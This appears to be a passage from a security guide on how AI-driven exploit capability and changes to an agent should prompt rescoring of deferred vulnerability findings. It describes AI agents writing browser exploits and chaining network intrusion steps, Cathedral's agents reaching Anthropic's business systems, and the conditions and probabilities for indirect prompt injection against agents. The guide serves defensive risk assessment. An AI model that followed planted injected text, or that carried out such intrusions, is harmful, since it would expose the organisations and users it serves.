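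The guide reproduces the Zero Day Clock, a chart by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, in which the time to exploitation has fallen to hours. Elsewhere the guide gives it as minutes. Both figures can only come from vulnerabilities that were exploited, so they measure how fast attackers move once they are interested, not how likely they are to become interested. In VulnCheck's records, about three in ten newly exploited CVEs were more than a year old. This is somewhat reassuring for a team that needs a few months, but it also means that a weakness can still be exploited after a year without attacks.

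Tests of AI systems that write exploits give firmer evidence of what attackers could do. Cloud Security Alliance reports that in Anthropic's laboratory, Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for Firefox, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 produced two under the same conditions.

Outsiders can't count on access to a model like that, so a test with a freely downloadable one is more informative. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and in the meantime anyone can study the fix to work out the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, tested GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on this task. The model built working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, though a victim would still have had to click once. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell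 and Stewart, 2026) describes the work as a controlled test, so it shows only what an attacker could have done to a browser with over 200 million users.

The result gives some support to OWASP's choice to weight a proof of concept almost as heavily as an active attack in AIVSS, at least where a public fix reveals the flaw. The result is harder to apply to agents. A company that repairs its own support agent publishes no fix for attackers to study. But a prompt injection is ordinary text, so attackers never had much of an exploit to write. Most of their delay comes from working out what the agent reads and getting the injection in front of it, and writing exploits faster doesn't shorten that by much.

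### Long chains of steps

Many findings look out of reach because the attacker would need several successes in a row. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this. They built an isolated company network, gave the agent a foothold on one machine and had it try to reach a protected file elsewhere. The two scenarios took nine and ten steps. A separate judge agent, running on the same underlying model, credited each step only if the evidence showed it had worked. The agents did best with a plan written by an expert, but they often failed even then. The causes included commands that broke easily, an unstable environment and mistakes with credentials.

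Dos Santos argues that agents lose track of long attacks because they keep everything in a context window, not because of a flaw in the model. If an agent stores its findings in a graph database, it can find an attack path with a routine query, and one such query returned an eight-step path in the synthetic lab. The graph could help an agent keep track of credentials, but it wouldn't fix a malformed command, and dos Santos leaves open how reliably a model would fill in the graph from raw tool output.

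Frequent failure also protects less than it seems to, because a small improvement in each step greatly raises the whole chain's chance of success. The table applies the multiplication rule for attack graphs to nine independent steps.

| Each step works | All nine work |
|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 13% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 63% |

A rating based on the length of the attack chain, such as "small" exposure in SSVC, can therefore become outdated even if no single step seems to have changed much.

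Models have become better at long attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen on long offensive tasks. By the end of the year, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, did as well on three new ranges with stronger defences as a Claude model from June. Neither model completed the hardest range.

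### Capability and how fast it spreads

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or increase about tenfold a year.

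NIST's formula for repeated 30-day periods shows why this worries people who defer findings. If an attacker has a 1% chance of exploiting a weakness this month and that chance stays the same, the chance over twelve periods is 11%. If the monthly chance doubled every 3.6 months, the total would be about 36%. But nobody has shown that the chance of an attack grows at the same rate as time horizons, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

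The trend seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because one plausible kind of error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A steady doubling time doesn't show that models overcome obstacles at a steady rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Models therefore moved from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

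AI also performs worse at work than on the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's internal use of AI and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

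This last gap is less reassuring for defenders than it might be. Models have improved most at tasks where a computer can check success, and much of hacking is like that, since a program can check whether an exploit ran or a stolen email arrived. An attacker who has a copy of the target can check thousands of attempts, but one attacking another company's agent may never find out whether the agent read the text.

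How soon criminals get these abilities depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer can monitor and restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but AISI points out that once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared scores on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index and found that the best open-weight model, GLM 5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap is shorter on general benchmarks, where *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it at 93 days on December 3.

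So if a team considers a network attack out of reach because only the best closed models could carry it out, that reason will hold for perhaps half a year. The same figures are of little use for predicting whether an agent will obey a hostile email, because these benchmarks test attacks on software and networks, not attempts to mislead another model. The company may also move its agent to a newer model that resists injections better, in which case an attacker with better tools could still do worse than before.

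### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents found paths into sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours, and that Anthropic confirmed limited access. The fullest account of both sides is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Washington Post reporting.

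Cathedral sells AI security tools to government and business, and its founders had worked for DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office. It ran its agents under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. The agents got in through weaknesses in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales, and reached meeting notes, pay and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced models. In its draft report, Cathedral called this a wake-up call for American companies because flaws in ordinary business software were enough to endanger one of the most advanced organisations.

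Anthropic gave a less dramatic account, saying Cathedral had spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to the outside tools. The researchers saw some business contact details and basic account records, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) adds that Anthropic cut off the access the same day. Anthropic had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice by keeping its access to data to a minimum.

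Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the newspaper's request. He thought that the researchers had found significant problems, that outside applications connected to company systems are a risk everywhere, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

The two accounts of the timing are compatible if the 12 hours began when the agents turned to the outside software. A team that rated only Anthropic's own software would have been right that it could withstand days of attack, but would have missed the way in. However, these attacks were carried out by AI agents, not on them, and neither account involves a model obeying planted text. One intrusion by a motivated specialist who had a legal invitation to try also can't show how often criminals succeed.

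### When the agent itself changes

A finding can come within reach even if attackers make no progress, because each of the five conditions for an indirect injection depends partly on choices that the agent's owner can change on any working day.

| Change | What it can open |
|---|---|
| A public web form now adds files to the agent's document store | The attacker has an input channel |
| The agent's search now covers a shared mailbox | The agent reads text it used to miss |
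| The supplier releases a new model version | The model complies more often |
| A developer adds a tool that sends email | The agent can do what the text asks |
| A manager turns off some approval requests | Nothing stops the action |

The size of the jump depends on which step had kept the probability low. In an invented example, an agent's document store is open only to staff, and an outsider has a 1% chance of getting a file into it. The agent then reads the file 80% of the time, the model complies 30% of the time, the agent always has the tool it needs, and the filter misses the attack half the time. The chance of success is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.12%. If the company adds the public web form, the first number becomes 1 and the chance rises to 12%. The model, tools and filter are unchanged, and a red team that repeated its old test would get the same success rate as before, because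 the testers put the hostile file in the store themselves.

A new model version is harder to judge because it can change several conditions at once, so the owner can't tell from the version number alone whether a finding has become easier or harder to reach. Claude Opus 4.6 found the injected page more reliably than older models but often recognised the attack, while GPT-5.5 was far more likely than GPT-5.4 to do harm with one combination of skills.

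There is little published advice on when to rescore findings. Cloud Security Alliance warns security chiefs that many of their metrics and risk assessments may be out of date and tells them to consider how to update them, but gives no interval or triggering event. Two of its diagnostic questions come closer to identifying a trigger. They cover whether the organisation controls what goes into its agents, including MCP servers, plugins and skills, and whether there is a real security gate between a code change and live use. A company with both would at least have a point at which to reopen old findings, although the guide doesn't recommend this.

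The decision rules for ordinary software offer a little more guidance, because CERT/CC and CISA both treat a change in exposure as a reason to revise the result. The daily EPSS updates capture news about attackers and their tools, but only for weaknesses with a CVE number. They can't reflect a change at one company, such as giving its agent a mailbox. The owner knows about that change before any attacker does, so it should be easier to track than changes in attackers and their tools.

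### Cheap methods and faster defenders

Attackers' incentives may matter more than their theoretical capabilities. Criminals tend to prefer cheap, simple methods, so they have little reason to attempt a ten-step attack chain if phishing still works. The intruders who broke into Langflow servers in 2026 used their access to mine cryptocurrency, as intruders have long done. The target matters too, since a $1,000 exploit may be worth the money against a browser with millions of users but not against a small firm's reporting tool.

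This is a good argument for deferring findings that sit behind long chains, but it gives little reason to defer injection findings. Tuning a text so that an agent's search returns it can cost cents, and sending an email costs less. An agent that strangers can write to is already exposed to these cheap methods.

Defenders have the same tools as attackers, and sometimes get them earlier. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source maintainers early access to Mythos so they could fix their own products. Mozilla reported using it to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, though the Cloud Security Alliance notes that only three warranted a CVE. The guide accepts that AI speeds up patches and reduces defects in new software, but argues that attackers still gain more because organisations can install patches only so fast. It recommends older precautions that make an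 attack harder even when a flaw is unpatched, such as dividing a network into segments and restricting what can leave it. Willison and others also recommend the second precaution for agents.

A run of critical disclosures in autumn 2026 tested this balance. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says some people called it "Black October" and reads the strain on emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people had been drawn into repairing the internet's software. The strain fits the pessimists' account equally well, though, and Lambert expects the rise in reported vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

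Unlike a browser maker, a company that runs an agent on its own servers can change it for every user at once, so attackers can't study a fix before users receive it. Microsoft closed EchoLeak this way, but the public announcement still came about five months after the discovery. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that security chiefs find out how long their company's fastest security-driven change to a live system in the past year took, using a real example instead of a written policy. A team needs that number if it defers a finding because it could fix it quickly once attacks began.
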